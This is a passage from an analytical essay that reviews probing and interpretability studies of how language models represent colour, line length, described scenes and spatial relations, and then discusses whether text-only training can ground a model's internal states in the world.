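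| Representation | $\tau$ | Selectivity of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fixed sentences, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, fixed sentences, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| PMI with neighbouring words | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |

A $\tau$ of 0.24 means that the model and CIELAB give the same ordering in about 62% of comparisons, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but far from a complete match. RoBERTa reached 0.33 in one layer when given each word alone, but scores in that condition varied greatly from layer to layer.

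Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode colour space markedly better than simple word statistics. The comparison with PMI supports this, but the comparison with fastText, a static word embedding, hardly does. FastText's $\tau$ of 0.23 is above the average for BERT's layers (0.19). The table also favours the language models by reporting each one's best layer, whereas fastText has only one set of vectors.

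The probe scores look much more impressive, but they have a weakness, because the probe's inputs depend partly on the judgements of people looking at the colour chips. Eighteen words are too few to train a probe, so the researchers gave each chip its own vector, an average of the word vectors weighted by how often speakers used each word for that chip. If 34 speakers call a chip "blue" and 17 call it "green", its vector is two thirds "blue" and one third "green".

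Suppose the vectors for "yellow", "green" and "blue" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which contain no information about how the colours are related. The chip in the example then has the vector (0, 1/3, 2/3). A probe could learn a typical $b^*$ for each word, say 80 for yellow, 20 for green and −40 for blue, and would place the chip at −20, between green and blue. It could also do well on new chips, because the speakers' choices of words already indicate where those chips lie.

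Shuffling the chips' coordinates does not control for this, because it also breaks the link between the chips and the names people gave them. A better control would give each word a random vector and leave the chips' coordinates unchanged. This weakness in the control may explain why every representation in the table has a selectivity between 0.70 and 0.78. The latitude result had a similar problem, since a list of countries was enough for a high score.

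The comparison without a probe avoids this problem and suggests that the models sort colours mainly into broad groups. In BERT, as in CIELAB, "violet" is close to "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black". But the models do not consistently order colours correctly within such groups.

Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", match CIELAB less well, while those that describe many different things match it better. Statements such as "the banana is yellow" did not detectably improve the match. These patterns are what one would expect if the vectors summarise word use, but they are equally compatible with the vectors carrying information about colours, because a phrase such as "Red Army" contains little such information.

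### Placing new words in a colour space

A model might know how colour words relate to one another without knowing which colours they name. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples would be enough for such a model to connect the words to a space outside ordinary language. They gave GPT-3, a text-only model with 175 billion weights, a prompt that paired colour names with RGB codes, the three numbers that set the red, green and blue light of a screen. The prompt contained the six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region of the space, such as shades of red. GPT-3 then had to name colours from other regions.

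They used the same method for directions. The position of a single 1 in a grid of zeros represented a direction. For example, a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". After examples of north, east and northeast, the model had to name south, west and southwest.

Web pages contain many tables of colour names and RGB codes, so GPT-3 could have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the whole colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This gave every name a different code but kept the distances between names the same. In another condition, they assigned the codes at random, which changed the distances too. The table shows the share of correct first answers on words that were not in the prompt.

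| Words | Original space | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated spaces as in the original one, so it was not just recalling codes. Its wrong answers for colours were an average distance of 96 from the correct colour, compared with 175 for random colour names. Four GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, scored between 0.06 and 0.11 on colours in the original space.

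A simpler possible explanation for the colour result is that the models copied names from the examples. The scoring accepted "blue" for "navy blue", and "blue" was always among the examples, so a model could score points by copying the name with the most similar code. This would work in a rotated space and fail in a random one. Patel and Pavlick report that a stricter scoring rule lowered the scores but left the trends the same, so copying probably does not explain everything. The result for directions is better evidence because the correct words were absent from the prompt.

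GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated spaces, in which "red" had the code of some other colour, as with the true one. The examples in the prompt, not the relations GPT-3 had learned between colour words, therefore determined which colour was red. The rotation also does not show where GPT-3 learned those relations. It could have learned them from descriptions of coloured things or from the tables of codes, since names with similar codes in a table still have similar codes after a rotation.

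### From layer to layer

Newer studies follow colour through the layers of larger models. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave four models the prompt "The description of color given as" followed by an RGB code in base 16, such as #9B081A. They compared the distances between the final activations with people's judgments of how similar the colours look. In Llama-3-8B, the activations formed a recognisable colour wheel in the early to middle layers that faded in later ones. The arrangements of musical pitch and taste similarly appeared and then faded, while the arrangement of emotions lasted longer.

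The prompts gave colours only as digits, without colour words, and similar colours usually have similar digits. A state that tracked the three numbers would therefore match human judgments to some extent, and the researchers did not test for this. The same applies to pitch, which the prompts gave as a frequency in hertz.

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) collected 8,521 plain colour descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages and 21,364 more fanciful ones, such as "garden's darkest night", in six. They tested five text-only models with 2 to 9 billion weights and another, PaliGemma2, that was also trained on images. They scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the pattern of similarities between descriptions in each model matched the pattern between the described colours in CIELAB.

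The match was weak. In samples of 122 plain English descriptions, it peaked between 0.20 and 0.26 in the five text-only models and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 in the last layer. In three of the five, the peak was at layer 0, where each token's vector does not yet depend on context. The best match in these three models therefore came from effectively static word embeddings, which is consistent with fastText's good results in the earlier study.

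Different inputs explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about where colour is clearest. The vector for "red" can carry the word's associations from the start, whereas a network has to combine several digits of a colour code to identify the colour.

Descriptions that included a basic colour term, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB much better than descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". Peak alignment was 0.31 to 0.41 with a basic term and 0.07 to 0.10 without. Loyola and colleagues suggest that basic terms call up standard colour categories. But repeated words could explain part of the effect. "Dark green" and "light green" name similar colours, and they also share a token, which makes their averaged vectors similar whatever the vector for "green" contains.

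The researchers also trained probes to classify colours, for instance as warm or cool, and the best was right 96.7% of the time. This shows only that the information is available, although they describe it as a test of function. Testing whether the model uses the information would mean editing an activation for "red" towards "blue" and checking whether the model then describes a cooler colour. None of these studies does this.

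### The same colours in several languages

The closest thing to an invariance test in this work is a comparison across languages. "Red", "rouge" and "rot" share few letters, so a state that is the same for all three does not depend on spelling. Loyola and colleagues took colours described in two languages, computed the similarities between descriptions within each language, and measured how closely the two sets of similarities agreed, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

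| Model | Layer 0 | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| PaliGemma2 3B (with images) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The languages match one another much more closely than the models match CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages, rather than the geometry of colour perception.

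However, this measure is weaker than invariance, which would require "red" and "rouge" to produce roughly the same state. It requires only that "red" is as close to "orange" in English as "rouge" is to "orange" in French. A model could get a perfect score with two separate colour maps of the same shape, one per language.

Repeated words may again raise the figures. "Verde oscuro" and "verde claro" share a word in Spanish, just as "dark green" and "light green" do in English. The two patterns would partly agree even if every word had an unrelated random vector, because speakers of both languages group similar colours under one word. This would also help explain why agreement is highest at layer 0, where overlap between tokens has the most direct effect. Agreement may be low in the last layer because that layer prepares the output of words in a particular language.

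Agreement across languages also doesn't show whether that agreement comes from perception or from language. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) explain in *What we talk about when we talk about colors* that colour categories are remarkably consistent across languages because people share the same mechanisms of colour perception, although the words do not line up exactly. Shared perception would produce shared patterns of word use, and a model that tracked only those patterns would still show the agreement.

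Exceptions such as Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue where English usually calls both "blue", would be more informative. If a model's state tracks the shade, it should be nearly the same for English and Russian descriptions of the same colour chip, and the distance between the states for two blue chips should not depend on the language. If the state tracks the category, the states for light and dark blue should be farther apart in Russian than in English.

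### Ratings for sight, touch and movement

Colour is one of many things people learn through the senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. Seven scales measured properties not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant or concrete a thing is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through senses such as sight or smell, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the hand, mouth or other body parts.

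The researchers measured how well two people agree with each other and used this as a benchmark. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that a model's agreement with people was below this benchmark.

| Models | Seven other scales | Senses | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and PaLM (text only) | 6 of 14 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4 and Gemini (text and images) | 10 of 14 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 10 |

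GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale relates to sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Training on images is a plausible reason, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways, and the companies have not published enough detail to separate the causes.

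These four models are several generations old, and the study examines their answers, not their activations. It also does not test colour directly. A model might have learned that bananas are yellow and still misjudge how strongly people associate bananas with sight compared with taste. Still, the result is a reason for caution about generalising from colour. People talk about colours a great deal, but text may contain much less about how it feels to swing a hammer.

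### What blind people learn from speech

People blind from birth learn about colour almost entirely through language, so they provide independent evidence of how much language can teach about it. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, asked 16 students who had been totally blind since early infancy to rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. On a map drawn from their rankings, the names formed a circle in nearly the order of the spectrum. The map accounted for 44% of the variation in their judgments, compared with 79% for sighted students, because the blind students differed more from one another. The blind students recalled learning about colours from conversations about rubies and sunsets and from advice on how to dress.

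Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, found a larger gap, with the rankings of all their totally blind participants falling outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Colour-blind participants produced the full circle when they ranked colour names, but the circle collapsed between red and green when they ranked the colours themselves. They could not have learned how the names relate just by comparing the colours, and presumably learned much of it from other people's speech. A circle of colour words is therefore poor evidence that whoever produces it can distinguish the colours.

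Marmor similarly argues that the blind students knew how colour names relate to one another but would be unable to point to the things the names describe if they suddenly gained sight. GPT-3 was in a comparable position before Patel and Pavlick's prompt gave it examples.

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has studied what else blind people know about colour. In *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color*, Kim, Yazzolino and colleagues asked whether this knowledge goes beyond verbal associations, such as banana with yellow. In the group's work, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while all the sighted participants did. Yet both blind and sighted participants judged two stop signs more likely to be the same colour than two cars. Barratt reports for the British Psychological Society that blind people also made much the same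 inferences as sighted people about entirely new objects.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, and having many colours would help only one object in each pair to serve its purpose. For example, it would help a fairy tale book but not an instruction manual. Blind participants' estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind and sighted participants alike gave more colours to objects such as the fairy tale book. Blind participants explained, for example, that colours catch a child's attention.

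GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. It also gave more colours to objects that benefit from them. For the difference within each pair, its correlation was 0.60 with blind people and 0.23 with sighted people, and the latter was not significantly above zero. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models trained on images, so these results are uncertain evidence about what a model can learn from text alone.

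Language also conveys visual information other than colour. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) asked people and models how likely someone is to see or hear something from various distances. Blind and sighted people agreed closely, and the judgments of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated highly with theirs, although both models underestimated what people can perceive.

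Blind people may also know an object's colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when grouping them.

This work shows that speech contains a good deal of information about how colours are related and what people use them for, but not that language models learn in the same way as people. Blind people combine what they hear with touch and with an understanding of why people make things colourful. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like that understanding or relies on the enormous amount of text it has processed.

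### Who separates the colour from the light?

People with colour constancy can often tell that a sheet under a red lamp is white, and usually call it white when they write about it. A text-only model that receives the word "white" does not have to separate the lighting from the surface colour, because the writer's visual system has already done so.

Naming conventions remove still more variation. In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny proposed that people choose colour labels with typical viewing conditions in mind, such as daylight outdoors. If so, writers will call a blueberry "blue" whether they saw it at noon or by candlelight.

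A model could therefore have a perfectly stable state for the colour of snow without any constancy of its own. According to Balthazar's argument about history, changing light can't help to make that state about surfaces, because hardly any of the change reached the model during training. The wording did vary, as when one colour appears as "crimson", "deep red" or a code. If the state stayed constant across such changes, that would count against the view that it tracks particular words. The state could still track the surface, the way the surface looks to people, or the category into which people put it.

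Colour offers some good tests of whether a model's state tracks a thing's colour or the colour word people use for it, because the two often differ. White wine is pale yellow, for example, and red hair is closer to orange. A state that tracks the colour should be closer to "yellow" for white wine than for white paint, while one that tracks the word should be much the same for both.

People also tend to mention an object's colour when it is unusual. Hauptman and colleagues cite *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) as finding that some smaller language models name the wrong colour for familiar objects, such as green for a banana, apparently because writers specify a banana's colour more often when it is green. Blind people do not seem to make this mistake. The smaller models' answers follow word frequency when it differs from the object's usual colour. GPT-4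 does better on unusual animals, giving brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, but these answers could come from explicit statements in its training text.

None of these tests requires a model to separate a surface's colour from the effect of its lighting, as vision does. A test of that ability would have to describe the lamp and the light coming from the sheet, and the model would have to infer the sheet's colour.

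## Line lengths and described scenes

When a model receives a colour word, the writer has already separated the colour from the lighting, but nobody does the corresponding work for the length of a line. Many emails, court rulings and source files break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict where the next break comes. A person typing can see the space running out, but a language model receives only tokens, without their lengths, so it has to compute the number of characters.

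In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines to fit a length limit. In their main example, lines may have up to 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model correctly breaks the line first. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

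### Equal lengths from different tokens

In this invented example of three unfinished lines, each word and the space before it form one token. The last column gives a crude estimate of length, the number of tokens multiplied by four, which is roughly the average number of characters in a token.

| Line so far | Tokens | Characters | Tokens × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| We sat by the old oak at night | 8 | 30 | 32 |
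| Government scientists disagree | 3 | 30 | 12 |
| We sat by | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The two longer lines share no tokens, but under a 40-character limit both have room for exactly ten more characters. A state that tracks length should be the same for both, which is the invariance test. It should differ between "Government scientists disagree" and "We sat by", which is the discrimination test. A state that tracked the number of tokens, an obvious alternative, would fail both tests.

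To see what Claude tracks, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at line-length limits from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on an early layer predicted the number of characters since the last break with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A token count would also predict this fairly well, because long and short words tend to average out in ordinary prose, so the score alone doesn't show that the model counts characters. The way the model computes the count is better evidence that it does.

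Attention heads, the units within a layer that carry information from one token to another, compute the character count. One head in the first layer attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then gradually shifts its attention to the tokens after the break. The share of attention still on the break indicates roughly how many tokens the line has. Once that share reaches zero, the head's default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each. The head raises the estimate if the tokens it attends to are long and lowers it if they are short. Other heads do the same at different points along the line. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

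The model thus starts from something like the rival and corrects it. The mechanism for lightness similarly relies on an assumption about what is typical. The result is not exact, and another kind of probe had a typical error of about five characters. The invariance is also imperfect. Some features (directions in the activations that respond to a particular property) respond to counts of about 20 to 45 characters, but more strongly in documents with long lines or when the line is nearly full. The activation at 30 characters therefore depends partly on the document, although part of it depends only on the count.

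### A curved code for the count

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a winding curve, not the straight line that the success of a linear probe might suggest. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among the averages. Ten features each respond to a different range of counts along the curve. One responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another to roughly 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot.

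Placing 150 counts on a straight line would either require very large activations or leave neighbouring values too close together to distinguish. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring values apart without becoming very long. The curve's ripples have much the same mathematical source as the circle of months, but they encode a position in a line of text, so the shape of a code does not show whether it encodes a season or a property of the page.

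The model uses this code. When the researchers erased the six dimensions, predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" line with other counts $c$, using the averages $\mu$:

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Making this change in only six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, altered whether the model broke the line.

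### Finding the limit

The model also needs the line-length limit to predict whether a word fits. At each line break, it has features for the length of the line just ended. Attention heads called boundary heads compare this length with the current count. A head attends from one token to another when the vectors it computes for them match. Boundary heads rotate the curves for counts and line lengths relative to each other, so that each count matches a slightly greater line length. The rotation raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs from at most about 0.25 to close to 1. The heads therefore attend strongly to the last line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the limit.

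One such head cannot distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, but several heads with different offsets together can. In the late layers, the space remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary ranked a position with a line break above one without about 91% of the time.

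The text does not fully determine the limit, as it does the count. Gurnee and colleagues use the opening of the Gettysburg Address as an example. Its first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters, and the next word, "fathers", would have brought it to 42, so the limit must be between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, so the limit could be 40, which is the true value, or 41.

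This makes the limit a better candidate for a distal property, since in ordinary documents it may be a setting in an email program or a court rule. However, the study does not establish how the model combines the lengths of several lines. The model may have a state for the limit itself, or it may compare the current line with earlier ones.

Other models have a similar code. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Linear probes for the character count reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 on Google's Gemma-2-9B and 0.79 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 on GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, so size was not decisive. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more. These results are weaker evidence of a count because every line had the same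 limit. The characters used and remaining always add up to 150, so a probe for one works equally well for the other. Gurnee's team avoided this problem by varying the limit.

### Characters that mislead the count

Knowing which heads do the counting allowed Gurnee and colleagues to construct something like an optical illusion. Some of these heads also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of changes to computer code, where it can make sense to count from the marker instead of the line break. When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to both the marker and the break, and the model no longer predicted a line break.

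Most other insertions had less effect. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters, and in most cases a line break remained the most probable next token. Few pairs strongly disrupted the prediction, and most of those occur in code. The "@@" also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter. It answered as if the line began after the marker.

They compare this with illusions in which colour constancy fails, such as a chequerboard with a shadow across it, though they do not claim that the two work in the same way. The comparison raises a familiar difficulty, because the state is wrong here if it is about the length since the last line break, but right if it is about the length since the last break or "@@". Calling it an error seems more reasonable. In prose the heads count from the line break, and in code listings they count from the marker where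 the relevant text begins. The count is useless for predicting the next break only when the marker is misplaced.

### Objects that move during a text

A described scene allows a different test of invariance, because many wordings can describe the same arrangement. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied BART and T5, two models trained on text alone. One set of texts listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Another came from text games in which a player moves through rooms, opens containers and picks things up.

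The researchers trained the models further on these texts and then used linear probes to predict the final state of each object. For the beakers, the probe used only the activations for the words that first described each beaker, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". These words are the same whatever happens later, but BART and T5 process the whole input before producing any output, so later instructions can affect the words' activations. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

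| Predictor | Single beakers | All beakers at once | Game objects | Whole game states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The last row shows how much of this success may be trivial. If no instruction affects an object, copying its opening description gives the right answer, as *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, by Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), cites later work by Kim and Schuster which found that most of the accuracy came from such cases. But copying cannot fully explain the probe's 75.5% accuracy. Only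 62.7% of the beakers ended as they began, so the probe must have been right about at least a third of the others.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They took two texts with the same opening, one in which someone drains the first beaker and one in which someone drains the second. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text's run into the first's, so that the model should treat both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original runs. For BART the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. Neither original text described two empty beakers, so the models had combined information about separate objects.

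Newer models process text only from left to right, so later instructions cannot change the activations at the words that first describe an object. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave such models a list of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, probes on CodeLlama-13B correctly identified which box held a mentioned object less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for chance. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% for chance.

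CodeLlama therefore seems to gather the relevant information when it has to complete the sentence, rather than keep a record of all the boxes as Othello-GPT does of the board. Gathering information this way is still compatible with invariance, but only for a state that the model computes on demand.

The method also causes errors in a test of discrimination. When an instruction removes an object, the model marks the object as removed but doesn't properly link the mark to a box. Tang and colleagues wrote texts that put one pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, then removed the one in Box 0. CodeLlama wrongly omitted the pill from the contents of Box 3 in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. Erasing the mark corrected about three quarters of these errors. The original texts never contained two objects of the same kind, so a model could answer correctly by tracking which objects had been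 removed instead of where each object was.

### Left, right, above and below

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of the spatial arrangement itself. They gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because each sentence names it.

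If the model had a simple spatial code, the probe direction for "left" would be exactly opposite to the one for "right". In a late layer, these two were within 15 degrees of being opposite, but "above" and "below" were 63 degrees off, and "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off, or nearly unrelated. When the researchers kept only the three dimensions in which the directions varied most, all three pairs came within about 12 degrees of being opposite. In this reduced space, the sum of "above" and "left" almost matched the direction for "diagonally above and left", while in the full space they were 66 degrees apart. Part of the activation therefore has the simple geometry, but the researchers chose that part because it fitted the directions well.

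They then added a direction to the activation just before the model answered where an object was. The answer changed to match the added direction in 74.3% of cases, including every case for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses its spatial code. The experiment does not quite show this, since adding the direction for "above" might just make the word "above" more probable. A better test would change the cup's position to "above the table" and then ask where the table is. If the model represents a scene in which the cup has moved, it should answer "below".

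The sentences "The cup is above the table" and "The table is below the cup" would make a good test of invariance, because they describe the same arrangement with opposite words. Tehenan and colleagues provide some relevant evidence. They found that activations for the second object in a sentence roughly mirrored those for the first. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) extends probes and interventions for spatial reasoning to English, Chinese and Arabic, but its causal evidence is also partial.

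Behaviour is less direct evidence of whether models build the same scene from different wordings. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) described rooms from 100 simulated houses in eight languages and tested 13 models. When asked to list the objects and how they were related, GPT-4o scored 93.3% in English but 55.1% in Arabic. Some part of its processing therefore depends on the language, but that part could be reading the description or writing the answer rather than representing the room.

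All the models did badly when they had to imagine the room from another viewpoint. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of simple questions about objects but only about 23% of questions about viewpoint. Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the harder questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes. These speakers answered none of the viewpoint questions correctly in any language. The sample is small, but it suggests that failing such a test does not show that someone lacks a representation of the room. The models' scores also do not show the limits of current systems, since the strongest models of 2026 were not tested.

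### Invariance with nothing behind the text

The line counter has much of what makes constancy impressive in vision. It handles varied inputs by relying on an assumption and correcting it, and unusual inputs can mislead it. But it tracks a property of the text. The characters lie behind the tokens only in the narrow sense that software produced the tokens from them. The tokens determine the characters completely, and nothing further back in the causal chain matters to the count. A line of 30 characters has the same length whether it is true, false or nonsense. A state can therefore be invariant in a demanding way without being about anything outside language.

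Described scenes lead to the same conclusion. If someone types "The keys are in the drawer", the model receives the same tokens, and so is in the same state, whether the keys are in the drawer, on the table or made up. In all three cases it would pass the invariance test if it responded in the same way to "The drawer has the keys in it", because the test uses $v(x)$, the value that the text gives, and a text can give a value for something that does not exist. The toad's input varies because real worms come nearer or move away, but the model's varies because people can choose different words, whether or not the keys exist.

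The state may still track more than word frequencies. "She moved the key from the box to the bag" and "She moved the key from the bag to the box" contain the same words equally often, but the key ends up in different places. A model that puts it in the right place each time must use the order of the words and what they mean together. Some facts about a scene are implied but never stated. If a chest contains only a key and someone takes the key, the chest is empty.

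Drożdż and Heilbron provide good evidence against explanations based on familiar combinations of words. They gave models short stories in which a character tidies a room, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to continuations that placed an object correctly or incorrectly. Some stories replaced ordinary objects with invented words such as "pothlard", and others with improbable ones, so that a character might put a volcano or happiness into a basket. The models assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least $10^{17}$ times lower than the ordinary ones, yet their accuracy stayed within three percentage points. Even Pythia-410m did about as well as the human participants, who chose the right continuation from two options 79.3% of the time.

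A model does not need to represent much of a scene to find the object in these stories, however. In the published examples, the object is always in the last place named in the last sentence that mentions it. A model that relied on this pattern would be using grammar and word order, not just word frequencies, but it would not need to keep track of a room. The beaker experiments are harder to explain this way, because a beaker's contents can depend on several instructions.

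A state that follows a description correctly can thus be about the described situation, not just the words, even when the situation is fictional. This doesn't settle whether the state is also about real keys. If the keys are on the table, someone who believes a note saying they are elsewhere has a false belief, while someone who reads the same sentence in a novel has made no mistake. Both readers may understand the sentence equally well and would pass the same tests of invariance.

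## Whether training ties internal states to the world or to word use

A belief about keys can be false because it is about real keys. A language model can have an internal state of this kind only if something connects the state to the world outside the text. In an influential 2020 argument, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller concluded that a model trained only on text has no such connection. They compared it to a highly intelligent octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands. The octopus knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer the messages itself. It can reply suitably to a message about coconuts, although it has no experience of coconuts and no way of connecting the signals with them.

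Bender and Koller (2020) expected the octopus in their thought experiment to fail eventually, such as when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reply that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. They therefore consider a version in which the castaways never notice that the octopus is replying. If the octopus's messages still mean nothing in that version, we cannot tell from a model's good answers what its states are about.

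The octopus has had no contact with coconuts, and it was rewarded only for predicting signals. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) focuses on the second handicap. It argues that because developers train a language model to predict tokens throughout training, its beliefs, if it has any, are about correlations between tokens.

Millière and Buckner observe that a network's training task does not determine which mechanism it develops. On a teleosemantic theory, however, what a state is about depends partly on what training selected the mechanism for. The training task therefore matters to a state's content even if it reveals little about the mechanism, so calling the argument a redescription fallacy is not a sufficient reply.

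### Learning about uranium from other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show that text-only models can overcome both handicaps. They ask whether an internal state can have referential grounding, meaning that it refers to something in the world regardless of how people interpret it. They don't claim that language models understand anything. Connecting the word "football" with pictures of footballs would not be enough for referential grounding, because it links one representation to another without explaining how the pictures connect to the world. On their account, a state refers to a thing if it carries information about the thing and a selection process, such as learning, favoured the state for carrying that information.

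Text-only models get information about the world from human writers, whose text reflects what people see, measure and handle. People also learn much of what they know indirectly. Most have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it still refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a language model is one more link in a chain of testimony.

The comparison shows that a system can represent a thing it has had no direct contact with, but not that it can do so without direct contact with anything. Someone who reads about uranium has handled other metals and felt heat and weight. The blind people who learned about colour from conversation could also draw on touch. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's complete dependence on writers makes it substantially different from the biological case.

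*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that human concepts depend on bodily experience and shared norms, and that a model learns only patterns in how people describe the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers externalist theories, which hold that meaning depends on a speaker's relations to their surroundings. These theories base meaning on action, social participation and inquiry that aims at truth, whereas language models acquire their states by predicting text.

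The lack of inquiry seems the most important of these differences for what a state tracks. A person who reads that a town lies at 52° north can check a map, ask how the writer knows, or go there. If the report is wrong, these checks can correct the belief, so the belief depends partly on the town itself. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, a widespread mistake has the opposite effect. Suppose the town's true latitude is 50°, but nine texts in ten say 52°. Training minimises the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the figure in the text. A model that gives 52° a probability of 0.9 and 50° a probability of 0.1 has an average of

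$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$$

while a model with the two probabilities reversed has an average of about 2.08. Training therefore pushes the model's answers towards the mistake.

The model still gets information about the town through the reports, so it remains linked to the world. But when a reported figure is wrong, pre-training rewards the model for predicting that figure rather than the true one.

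### Fine-tuning for accuracy

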